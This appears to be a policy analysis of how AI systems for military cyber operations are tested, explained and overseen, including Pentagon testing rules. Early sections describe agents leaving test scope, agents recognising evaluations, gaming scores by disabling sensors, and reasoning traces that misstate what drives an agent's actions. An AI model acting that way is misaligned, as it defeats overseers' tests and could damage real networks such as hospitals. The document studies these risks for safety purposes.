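The tests resemble military use more than ordinary use in one respect, because the models ran without classifiers that block attacks, and an offensive military agent couldn't use such classifiers either. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all stress that the public versions have them, but that is a good answer only for the general public. The length of the runs also resembles military use. In Anthropic's incidents, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

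Military test set-ups can fail in almost the same ways. A range can have an unnoticed path to another network, and a fictional target can share its name with a real one. Testers should try every outward path before the first run and block out-of-scope connections in the network itself, as in the gate described earlier, because an instruction in the prompt works only if the agent obeys it. They should also watch runs live. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the agent's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated led it to the same conclusion.

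Armed forces face a specific danger of their own because they train and test agents on ranges with simulated hospitals and power plants, which the agents may damage without consequences. An agent that later mistakes a real network for another exercise, as Mythos 5 apparently did, might damage a real hospital too.

### Agents that recognise a test

Agents may also notice that they are being tested, or find a way to score well without doing the task. METR raised this problem in its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider its measurements of the model robust. AISI has reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI and one of its human operators.

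Cheating is the easier of the two problems to deal with. If testers measure containment by counting alerts, an agent can score well by switching off a sensor. Testers should instead base the score on records that the agent can't change, such as the attacker's log of which machines he controlled.

Recognition does more damage to the meaning of a pass. Suppose an agent would leave its scope in a share *v* of real operations, but recognises a test with probability *r* and always behaves well when it does. The rate that testers measure is then

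(1 − *r*) × *v*.

If *v* is 10% and *r* is 80%, they will measure about 2%, and there is a 13% chance that 100 runs will show no violations. More runs make the estimate more precise, but it converges on 2% rather than 10%. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to malware that stays inactive in an analyst's sandbox until it reaches a real target.

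An agent's recognition that it is in a simulation can also raise the measured rate of harmful actions. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Anthropic models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Both did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. If they would have stopped on a real network, 30% is too high an estimate of how often they would take such actions there. But Mythos 5 also said that its environment was simulated when it wasn't, so accreditors should not assume that an agent can tell a simulation from a real network.

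Testers can estimate how much recognising a test affects an agent's behaviour by giving it the same task on an obviously artificial network and on a close copy of a real one. A large difference in behaviour shows that the results depend on how real the network looks. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that recognition has no effect, since the agent may have recognised both networks as tests.

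Longer experience in real use also helps. Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, only during monitored use inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long runs across networks had been hard to test in a short period. The institute still considers testing before deployment necessary, but wants more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. For a military agent, passing tests on a range would then justify a limited trial on a live network, and the results would decide whether its use should be expanded.

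## Explanations and human oversight

In a limited trial on a live network, people review the system's output to keep its errors from causing harm. Analysts judging an alert want to know why the software raised it, and officers asked to approve a disconnection want to know why the software proposed it. Researchers have built many tools that generate explanations, but an explanation may misrepresent how the software reached its result, and even a correct one may not help the analyst decide.

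### Explaining one alert

Feature attribution divides a model's score among the features of its input. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. For example, a detector might raise an alarm when its score exceeds 0.5 and use only two features of a session: whether it uploads an unusually large amount of data, and whether the machine is contacting the destination for the first time.

| Large upload | New destination | Score |
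|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 |

A session with both features scores 0.80 more than a session with neither. SHAP divides this 0.80 using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. The rule adds the features one at a time, in every order, and averages each feature's contribution across the orders. If the upload comes first, it adds 0.20 and the destination then adds 0.60. In the other order, the destination adds 0.10 and the upload adds 0.70. The upload gets (0.20 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.45, and the destination gets (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35.

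LIME makes altered copies of the session, has the detector score them, and fits a formula in which each feature adds a fixed amount. Copies that resemble the original usually get more weight. If all four combinations had equal weight, LIME would also give 0.45 and 0.35, but its formula would predict a score of about 0.78 for the alert instead of 0.90. The prediction would be too low because adding fixed amounts can't reproduce a score that jumps only when both features are present.

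Two features have only two possible orders, but 20 features have more than two quintillion, so most tools work from a random sample.

An analyst could easily misread these numbers. Without the large upload, the alert would have scored 0.70 less, not 0.45 less. The numbers also depend on the session that SHAP uses for comparison. On a backup server, where large uploads are ordinary, SHAP would assign nothing to the upload and 0.60 to the destination. Above all, the numbers would be the same for an intruder stealing files and an administrator making her first backup to a new site. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) warns that SHAP and LIME describe associations inside a model and don't by themselves establish causes or correctness.

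### Faithful or useful

An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation the model performed, and useful if it helps a person make better decisions.

An explanation that lists 2,000 byte positions, each with its exact contribution to the score, could be perfectly faithful but help no one. A separate program, meanwhile, might look up an alert's destination, find it on a list of servers that a known group uses, and display the match next to the alert. If the detector had no access to the list, the match can't be why it raised the alarm, but it is probably the most useful information on the screen.

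A faithful explanation can even do harm in target identification. SKYNET gave its highest score to a journalist's phone, and an explanation of that score might have cited his travel between Peshawar and Lahore. An analyst could easily have taken the travel as further evidence that he was a courier, although the score already reflected it.

Testers can measure faithfulness without users, by changing the input and seeing how the score changes. Measuring usefulness requires a trial with people, which costs more, and developers often skip it. *PROVEX* (2025), for example, adds explanations to an intrusion detector and calls them helpful based on its authors' analysis and feedback from their peers.

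### Comparing the methods

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detected Android malware, one malicious PDF files and one flaws in source code, so none of them read network traffic. To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the features that a method ranked highest and recalculated the score, which should collapse quickly if the ranking is right. They also ran each method several times on the same input and compared the top features. These are averages over the four networks:

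| Method | Reads the model's internals | Score remaining as top features go (lower is better) | Top features shared between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.43 | 100% | 0.3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Yes | 0.45 | 100% | 0.05 |
| LIME | No | 0.58 | 35% | 0.2 |
| Gradients | Yes | 0.60 | 100% | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | No | 0.70 | 29% | 180 |
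| SHAP | No | 0.82 | 28% | 4.8 |

The three methods that only query the model rely on random alterations, so an analyst who ran one of them twice on the same file could get two quite different explanations. On one of the malware detectors, their explanations were empty or meaningless for more than 65% of the data, mainly because randomly altering a harmless app rarely made it look malicious. This is a problem for anyone trying to find out why a detector let something pass.

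Warnecke and colleagues recommended the first two methods in the table. An outside examiner of a commercial product often can't use them because the vendor keeps the model's internals secret. All six methods could also be manipulated. LIME and SHAP, for instance, query a model with artificial inputs that don't resemble real ones, so a dishonest vendor could design the product to detect those inputs and answer them with a second, more acceptable model.

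The ranking hasn't held up on network traffic. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) replaced top-ranked features with average values and measured how well each feature's supposed importance correlated with the change in score. For neural networks, SHAP scored 0.63, Integrated Gradients 0.57 and LIME 0.28, where 1 is perfect. In versions that take network protocols into account, SHAP scored 0.62, Integrated Gradients fell to 0.43, and LIME fell to −0.07, which is no better than a random ranking. Standard LIME returned exactly the same top features every time on two of the four datasets, so an explanation can be repeatable without being faithful.

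*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) was less favorable to SHAP, finding that a logic-based method was more stable and that SHAP sometimes failed to highlight features that matter for security. However, part of this comparison used a different standard, which was whether explanations agree with how the attacks are known to work. A faithful explanation should leave out any feature the detector ignores, even one that experts consider important.

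A force has to test an explanation tool on its own detector and traffic, and should repeat the test when the network changes. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), of the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, note that explainability often degrades when the data shift, even in fairly constrained tasks such as recognising objects in images. They treat the kind of explanation a commander needs as an open question.

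### Trees that exposed shortcuts

Explanations have been most convincing when used to discover that a model learned the wrong thing. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trustee, a tool that queries a model many times and fits a small decision tree to its outputs, which a person can then read.

They tried it on a published neural network that distinguished traffic inside a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic almost perfectly. The network read the first 784 bytes of each session. A decision tree with three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, reproduced all of its decisions on the test data. Those bytes had nothing to do with VPNs. The recordings of ordinary traffic included an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position usually held different information in the two sets. Byte 49, for example, was usually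 a protocol number in the VPN sessions and part of a machine's hardware address in the others.

Next, the researchers altered the three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble ordinary traffic. The model's F1 score stayed at 0.955, although it would have got every VPN session wrong if the tree had described the whole model. The network had learned other shortcuts, and its performance fell to chance only after the researchers scrambled the first 128 bytes. An explanation can therefore match every decision in a test and still omit most of what the model relies on.

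Larger trees are harder to use. The faithful tree for a classifier trained on CICIDS2017 had 899 nodes, too many for a person to follow. Pruned to its main branches, the tree showed that the classifier recognised one attack, Heartbleed, entirely by the size of the largest packet that the victim's server sent back. An intruder who stole less data at a time might have evaded the classifier.

A follow-up, *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), used the trees to repair the data. The first tree relied on the time-to-live counter, the same field that revealed the attacks in DARPA's 1999 recordings. The researchers collected new traffic without that flaw, found that the next model relied on another irrelevant field, and collected traffic again. After that they saw no obvious shortcuts. LIME and SHAP had also pointed to the counter, but not conclusively. More recently, *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) proposes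 a partly automated way to search encrypted traffic data for shortcuts without reference to any particular model.

The same technique should work for target identification. A tree might show, for example, that a classifier of enemy command servers depends on a field that the force's own collection software adds. In either task, Jacobs and colleagues stress, one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but a model with no known shortcuts may still be untrustworthy. Analysts facing a queue of alerts can't do this work, because it takes a specialist with time to investigate.

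### Do explanations help analysts?

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that few studies have examined how different signals of a model's confidence affect analysts' decisions.

In a small trial reported in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. Participants made the correct decision 65% of the time with a confidence bar, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a counterfactual (which shows what would have changed the recommendation), and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional rationale. Counterfactuals required the most mental effort. Some novices accepted the written rationales uncritically, yet the paper's guidelines recommend rationales as the main style for junior analysts.

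Every participant in the trial received an explanation, so the trial can't show that any of the four styles is better than no explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, urges caution about the small sample. The trial tested usefulness, and because the recommendations came from a fixed template, it could not test whether the explanations were faithful to a working detector.

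### What a reasoning trace is worth

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning as they work. This trace is easier to read than a list of feature scores, but it is itself an output of the model and can leave out factors that influenced the agent's actions.

In the restarted runs of Mythos 5, for example, the agent could voice far more doubts and still go ahead about as often. A supervisor who relied on those doubts to predict its behaviour would have been wrong in many runs.

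Testers can check how much an agent's written reasoning affects its actions by restarting a run under the same conditions with one step of that reasoning changed. If the written reason was "the address is on the target list" and the agent attacks just as often after testers change it to "the address is not on the list", that reason wasn't causing the attacks. Testers have to do this on a cyber range, and repeat it many times because the agent's behaviour varies.

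An agent's trace is still worth reading, because if the agent writes that it is about to leave its scope, a monitor can stop it and an investigator has an excellent lead. A trace with nothing alarming in it is much weaker evidence. It may also be getting weaker, since OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability, roughly how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does, fell in GPT-6 Astra. When a trace and a log of the agent's actions disagree, the log should count for more, provided the agent did not write it.

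Traces are also long. Mythos 5's run had 1,881 actions, and a supervisor who spent ten seconds reviewing each would need more than five hours.

### Forty-two analysts

Even if each alert takes two minutes instead of the five assumed earlier, the example network's 10,090 alerts a day take 336 hours, which is the work of 42 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If analysts work five days a week and the network runs all seven, the force needs 59 analysts, not counting cover for leave and training.

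Two minutes is a short time to decide whether a 3 a.m. login came from an intruder. A team of ten would have less than half a minute per alert if it had to clear the whole queue.

The work is also monotonous. An analyst who reads 240 alerts in a shift will see about two hostile sessions. If she dismissed every alert without looking, she would be right more than 99% of the time. An explanation that made each check faster would help, but one that takes a minute to read would use up half the time she has for each alert.

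### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, such as a recommendation to disconnect a healthy server. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

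The most relevant experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible fraud. Each of 167 professional security analysts judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and short justifications, another worked without the agent, and a third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had set it.

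The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email falsely labelled "harmless", with a justification adapted from a harmless message, and one harmless email falsely labelled "malicious".

| Planted error | Analysts who saw the verdict and were wrong | Analysts without the agent who were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email, labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |
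| Harmless email, labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |

The difference in the first row is almost certainly not due to chance, though the one in the second row could easily be. The data fit the claim in Bono's summary that analysts weren't prone to accepting the agent's verdicts of malicious activity without scrutiny, but false reassurance from the agent nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed an attack.

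Some of this agreement was reasonable rather than biased, because the instructions said that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. Analysts who saw the verdicts also recognised 86% of the harmless emails that the agent had labelled correctly, compared with 65% for analysts who didn't see them. But the trial shows that a person's approval of a "harmless" verdict adds less protection than it seems to. The trial can't show whether the verdict or the justification misled the analysts, because they saw both.

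Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts shouldn't review emails the agent considers harmless. With that rule and the agent's real verdicts, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This may be a sensible trade-off for a company's reported emails. On a military network, the same rule would leave nobody looking for intrusions the software misses, unless the force searches for them separately.

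The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting took extra work or when they already viewed AI favourably. Many approval screens probably make this worse. An officer will refuse fewer disconnections if she can approve one with a single click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the log entry that triggered an alert might therefore help more than a persuasive written explanation. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it uses up much of the time the software saves.

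Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) were more concerned about over-reliance on language models than about the models' fabrications, and most wanted to keep a person in the loop. Many were willing to adopt the models anyway, citing competitive pressure. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers gave a security team an AI assistant and told the analysts to treat its output as support, not as an authority. Two of the researchers had first used the assistant themselves until they were comfortable relying on its output to close tickets. This doesn't prove that they relied on it too much, since the output may have been right.

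The same ambiguity affects reports of growing trust. Analysts using an assistant called CyberAlly at first verified everything by hand and later stepped in only when necessary, according to *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025). This may have been a justified response to a good record, but analysts who had stopped paying attention would behave the same way. Only a test with known errors can distinguish the two.

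All of these experiments are civilian. Military operators have different training and answer to a chain of command, which could make them more careful or more inclined to defer to a system their superiors have approved.

### Approval, veto and review

A person can oversee an automated action at three points.

| Form of supervision | Time available | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
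| Approval before each action | As long as the reviewer takes, while the intruder keeps working | Wrong machines and actions outside the scope, before they do harm | Intrusions for which the system proposed nothing |
| Veto during a delay | The length of the delay, say 60 seconds | Obvious mistakes, if someone is watching | Mistakes that take longer than the delay to recognise |
| Review afterwards | Hours or days | Repeated mistakes, gradual changes and some missed intrusions | Harm that nobody can undo |

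Suppose a gate limits the software to 20 disconnections an hour and a proper check takes two minutes. One analyst can approve them all in 40 minutes of each hour. Above 30 an hour, the queue grows until the rush ends, and a rush would come during a large attack. Under a veto with a 60-second delay, she gets half the time she needs for each check, even when the requests arrive one at a time.

If the analyst leaves her desk, a system that needs her approval takes no action, while one that she can only veto carries out every action it proposes. Approval is therefore safer when a mistaken action would be hard to reverse, and a veto is safer when delay would let an intruder spread. A force could require approval before the system disconnects a server that schedules medical evacuations, allow a veto before it disconnects an ordinary laptop, and review its decisions to record more detail about a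 suspicious account only afterwards.

Reviewing a system's decisions afterwards is usually undervalued. One wrong disconnection of a printer looks reasonable, but a reviewer who sees that the same printer has gone offline every night for a week will recognise the mistake. This requires adequate records and someone with time to read them.

In offensive operations, human oversight depends mostly on prior approval. Operators have little chance to veto the actions of an agent that rarely contacts them, and a later review can't restore a clinic's lost data. If the agent selects machines during the operation, humans have to approve the conditions for selection in advance.

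### How the Army supervises its agents

Public knowledge of current practice comes from officials' statements. Army Cyber Command builds and trains its agents in Task Force Lexington, which began in April 2026 with roles such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. It has since mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents, according to MeriTalk. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* reported that about ten technically experienced people handle the training.

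Each Army agent trains for one human work role and needs Job Qualification Readiness approval before it receives missions. This gives commanders a familiar procedure and keeps each agent's job narrow. But commanders can infer less from an agent's qualification than from a soldier's. A soldier who can analyse one compromised computer can usually analyse a slightly different one, but an agent may not be able to, and a software update can change how it behaves. The Army hasn't published what its agents have to do to qualify or how often they are allowed to fail.

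Once deployed, agents report to a human team every day. Ceder reported in Military Times that the command's governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, but in October 2026 Eubank said that all work still had a human in the loop.

It isn't clear whether a daily check amounts to review or approval. It is review after the fact if the agent acts on the network between checks, but closer to approval if the agent only produces analysis that people read before anyone acts. Both may apply, depending on the agent's role.

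The volume of work to check is a problem either way. Eubank also said that an agent could complete in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If checking such work takes an officer a tenth as long as doing it, checking those two days of output would take about two and a half weeks. The daily checks must either cover only a sample or rely on other software, and it would help if the command specified which.

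Brian Hermann of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) has described introducing AI into cyber defence in phases. AI would first write response rules for people to review and approve, and operators would later let some of the rules take effect immediately. According to MeriTalk, he wants to automate 75% to 80% of a defensive operator's daily work, and argues that a person can't be kept in the loop for everything because adversaries are using AI. He also said the Pentagon isn't yet ready for AI to make such decisions alone at scale.

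Approving rules uses people's time far better than approving individual actions, because one decision can cover thousands of sessions. For the same reason, a bad rule can do thousands of times as much damage as one wrongly approved action. Reviewers can reduce this risk by testing each proposed rule on the previous week's traffic before it takes effect and counting the harmless sessions it would have blocked.

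Hermann described the next step as "starting to feel comfortable" with rules that take effect right away. Comfort is a poor test of whether to take that step, since people who over-rely on a system feel comfortable with it too. A better test would be the share of bad rules that reviewers caught in the first phase and the number that the system still proposes.

### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. It didn't announce the change, but Bloomberg reviewed the unreleased document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous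 systems.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The reply and the chapter can both be accurate, because the chapter describes a possible future rather than current practice. The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation doesn't replace human thinking.

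Bloomberg's account doesn't mention cyber operations, but "monitoring" could mean anything from having enough time to veto an action to watching a screen that nobody can keep up with. An official who accredits a target-identification system would need the doctrine's phrase expressed in numbers: how many targets the system proposes per hour, how many people monitor them, and how long they have before each action takes effect.

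### Can a weaker overseer help?

Many people doubt that oversight can work once the software outperforms its overseers. Suppose a model decides correctly 95% of the time and an analyst working alone 80% of the time. Combined accuracy falls to 80% if her judgement prevails whenever they disagree, and stays at 95% if she always defers to the model.

Some evidence supports the doubters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone, and that gains are more likely where people outperform the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which a model had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Even those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 29% of the time.

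An overseer can often prevent a wrongful disconnection by noticing that something is wrong, even if she doesn't know the right answer. Suppose the model proposes 1,000 disconnections, 50 of them wrong, and she blocks 60% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. She prevents 30 mistakes and blocks 19 justified actions, which is worthwhile if the mistakes would have done more harm than the justified actions would have prevented. Her oversight can help in this way even if she is worse than the model at finding intruders on her own.

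*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) supports this. In that study, people working alone did worse than the AI on every requirement they had to check. With the AI's help, they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from accepting correct advice than they lost from accepting bad advice. However, checking whether a court file meets a written requirement is easier than checking an intrusion, because all the evidence is in the file.

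The doubters' better argument is that oversight becomes less worthwhile as models improve. If only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the same overseer prevents six mistakes in 10,000 proposals and blocks about 200 justified actions. Oversight is then worthwhile only if a mistake does more than about 33 times as much harm as blocking a justified action. This is the base-rate problem again, with the person as the detector. It may well be better to let the software act alone when the action affects a laptop, but when an attack might hit a hospital, the harm from a mistake would easily exceed that threshold.

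Testers can measure whether an overseer catches 60% of the errors by planting known errors among the system's proposals, as Bono did, and counting how many the reviewers stop. They also count how many correct proposals the reviewers refuse, since someone who refused everything would catch every error. The software must not carry out any planted action that a reviewer approves. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%, which is precise enough to distinguish an effective check from a nominal one. Giving explanations to one group of reviewers and not to another would also show whether the explanations are useful.

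Planted errors have to be rare and realistic. Bono put two in every 25 emails, and reviewers who see errors that often will be more suspicious than they would be after a month with few or no errors. A command could instead plant a few each week for a year, though the results would be somewhat less precise.

Testers can plant only errors that they understand, so the method does not address the doubters' main worry, that a model with more knowledge than its overseers may make errors nobody would recognise. Old cases help a little. If an intrusion was discovered only after six months, testers can give reviewers the records as they stood on the first day, along with the model's mistaken verdict, and see whether anyone objects.

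## Testing rules and legal review

Planting errors every week for a year, or attacking a model with full knowledge of its internals, takes time and money. A command that wants a tool quickly will be tempted to skip such tests unless a rule requires them. The Pentagon's public rules set out in fair detail what testers have to do, but they contain no test results, so outsiders can't tell how closely anyone follows them.

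### Rules for offensive tools

The main rules for testing offensive tools are in Instruction 3600.03, the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026). It took effect on July 15, 2026, and replaced a January 2022 version that the Pentagon hadn't cleared for public release. It applies to tools for disrupting or destroying things in an adversary's network and to tools for getting in and collecting information beforehand, whether a command buys them or its own programmers write them. Any code whose decision logic causes an attack effect counts, and the instruction names machine learning. It would cover a classifier that picks the server for an agent to disable, as well as ECHOTRIBBLE's agents if the Army fields them.

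The instruction doesn't apply to

- the NSA's testing of its tools for signals intelligence,
- activity under Title 50, the part of US law that covers intelligence work, unless someone expressly authorises it and aligns it with operations under Title 10, which governs the armed forces,
- public software that nobody has modified, or
- tactics that use functions already present on the target.

These boundaries matter most for target identification. The instruction would probably not cover an NSA model that searches for an adversary's accounts, as SKYNET searched for couriers' phones, even if Cyber Command put an account the model found on a target list. Testers would have to examine the tool used to attack the account, but not the model that found it.

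Language models complicate the exclusion for public software. If a team downloads an open model and writes a 50-line program that lets the model issue commands on an adversary's network, the model itself is still unmodified public software. The program needs testing because it causes an attack effect, but it can't do so without the model. Testing the two together is the only sensible approach, though the instruction doesn't explicitly require it. The exclusion shouldn't cover a version that a vendor supplies without the usual safety filters, since the public can't get it.

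### What testers have to consider

The instruction lists 23 test considerations, one of which, combat assessment, has three parts. Many are ordinary concerns of military buyers, such as maintainability, training and compatibility. A few bear more directly on software that chooses targets or acts alone:

| Consideration | What testers ask | What it could reveal about a learned system |
|---|---|---|
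| Collateral damage assessment | What harm might the tool do to systems, people or organisations that aren't the target? | Harm from choosing the wrong machine, if the test includes wrong choices |
| Misuse | Could someone use the tool wrongly or improperly? | Actions outside the operation's scope, on a generous reading |
| Reliability | Does it keep working as required? | Differences between repeated runs of the same task |
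| Co-optability | Could someone else take over or reuse the tool, and how much effort would it take? | Whether an adversary can redirect an agent |
| Mission environment | Does it work under the conditions of the mission, including the threat? | Whether test results hold on the adversary's network |

The list includes neither target identification nor interpretability. Testers could examine target identification under "performance", but that heading is so broad that they could instead report that the tool disabled its target in 50 out of 50 runs, without testing how often it would have picked the right target.

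The detailed standards and metrics are in a guidebook dated August 2024, on a website open only to authorised people. It may well have a chapter on target identification. Restricting some of the guidebook makes sense because an adversary who knew how the Pentagon measures a tool's detectability might learn how to detect the tool. It's harder to see what an adversary would gain from knowing that testers must report how often a tool picks the wrong machine.

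The table also marks where testers can observe each property. Battle damage assessment, or determining what an attack did to its target, can only take place in "red space" (networks that an adversary owns or controls), so testers can't do it on a cyber range.

Before finishing a test plan, the responsible organisation has to assess how the tool might interact with critical infrastructure and other dangerous systems, including nuclear command and control, and set strict boundaries for the test. The agents that escaped from civilian tests in 2026 show why these precautions are needed. The instruction also recommends using, whenever reasonable, the National Cyber Range Complex, a group of closed ranges that Pentagon organisations can use for free.

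### Evaluation and retesting

Evaluators "must be able to conduct an independent evaluation" of each tool. They determine whether it meets its technical requirements, which is verification, and record the conditions under which it would fail its mission. Recording these conditions suits learned models well. For example, an evaluator could write that a classifier works on networks where it can monitor at least 20 machines but is unreliable with fewer. Evaluators must also keep assessing tools in use, with data from real operations.

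However, under the instruction each service names a lead, such as its own cyber command, to oversee both the development and the testing of its tools, so the evaluators aren't in a separate organisation. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads the Pentagon's independent testing office and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, but approves test plans only for programmes on an oversight list. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size.

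No change to a tool automatically triggers a new test. Developers and testers have to tell the lead about updates and changes in the target's environment, and they recommend a retest if the risk to the mission justifies it, but the lead decides. This is reasonable for ordinary software, where a reviewer can often see from the changed lines what might break, but retraining a model doesn't produce changed lines that a reviewer can read. The lead would do better to require a fixed set of tests after every retraining and decide case by case whether to do more.

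Previously approved tools keep their approval and their old test results. A classifier approved in 2024 therefore doesn't need a new evaluation until somebody modifies it or asks to use it for a new purpose.

### Waiving the tests

A combatant commander (the head of a joint command such as Cyber Command or one of the regional commands) may waive some of the considerations in an emergency, but never all of them. If an operation runs under Cyber Command's authority, the regional commander has to ask the head of Cyber Command for the waiver. The request covers the urgency, any earlier testing and the risk of using the tool without the tests, and includes a legal review. The regional commander can ask for a waiver without a time limit, but the head of Cyber Command decides how long it lasts. The head of Cyber Command is also a combatant commander, so he seems to be able to approve his own waiver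 requests for his command's operations.

Waivers are defensible because the adversary may fix the flaw that a tool exploits before anyone could finish a full test. The organisation responsible for the tool also has to complete the skipped tests afterwards and report the results, including any unintended consequences, in an annual summary. But the instruction sets no deadline for those tests. A commander could waive the collateral damage assessment and use the tool months before tests show that it also disables hospital equipment. The results could then prevent harm only in later operations.

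The service can also avoid a test by deciding, before testing starts, that a consideration doesn't apply to a particular tool. This is less conspicuous than a waiver and may matter more. The service may take urgency and available resources into account, and it has to write down a detailed rationale, but it doesn't have to run the test later, as it would with a waiver. An official who wanted to skip a difficult test of collateral damage would find this easier than asking Cyber Command. The working group that oversees the rules can read the rationale, which provides some protection if its members have time.

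### The manual for AI

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), contains much of what the rules for offensive operations lack. It requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The data must share no examples with the training data, represent real operating conditions, and include unfamiliar situations and erroneous inputs. The set should also grow over time. These requirements address several of the errors that civilian researchers found in each other's work, especially the gradual tuning of a model to its test data.

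Testers also get access to the model's training data and technical details, and the manual tells them to seek the trained parameters through the contract. This access lets them try attacks that require full knowledge of the model and use the more stable explanation methods. However, a vendor can refuse access if the contract doesn't require it.

The tests have to include poisoning, evasion, extraction and "interrogation", in which an adversary queries a model to learn about it. Testers also have to evaluate how well people can interpret the model's decisions and whether users notice when it behaves unexpectedly. After the system enters service, testers have to help detect drift in time, and the programme's managers must write down in advance what will trigger another test. According to the manual, training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a test result for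 one shouldn't count for the other.

The manual's treatment of error rates is weaker. It lists accuracy, precision and recall as example metrics without setting a minimum for any of them, and it omits the false-alarm rate. Precision reflects the base rate only if the test data have a realistic share of hostile events. On a test set that is half hostile, the detector from the example network would have a precision of 99.9%, compared with 0.9% on the network itself. The manual's requirement for representative data should prevent this mistake, but only if testers apply it to the share of attacks as well as to their type.

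The manual's largest gap is that it explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", because procedures for testing them aren't mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It therefore leaves out agents built on language models, such as those the Army is training in Task Force Lexington, and most of the defensive agents that researchers train in simulators. Oddly, the manual also tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which are mainly a problem of generative AI.

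Excluding these systems was honest, since a bad procedure can give false confidence, and they remain subject to the Pentagon's general rules for testing software. But by 2026 the exclusion covered much of what the Army was building. The Pentagon promised in the manual to update it when procedures mature, and it isn't clear whether it has done so. The July 2026 instruction for offensive tools doesn't settle this, because it cites other test manuals from the same day in December 2024 but not this one.

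Because of that omission, a tester who follows the offensive rules will see that they cover machine learning but won't find a direct reference to the manual on testing it. The two documents are linked indirectly, through a general instruction on operational testing that both refer to. But the AI manual covers systems that the Pentagon acquires, while the offensive rules also cover code that a unit writes for itself. If Cyber Command's staff really are making their own "home brew" AI, the manual's stricter rules may not apply to it.

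### Rules for detectors

The rules for offensive tools don't apply to a purely defensive detector, because it is neither an attack tool nor an exploitation tool. The AI manual applies if the detector uses supervised learning and comes through the acquisition system. The Department of War's Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), has the broadest scope. It took effect on February 25, 2026, and covers all the department's systems, including prototypes and software developed outside any acquisition programme.

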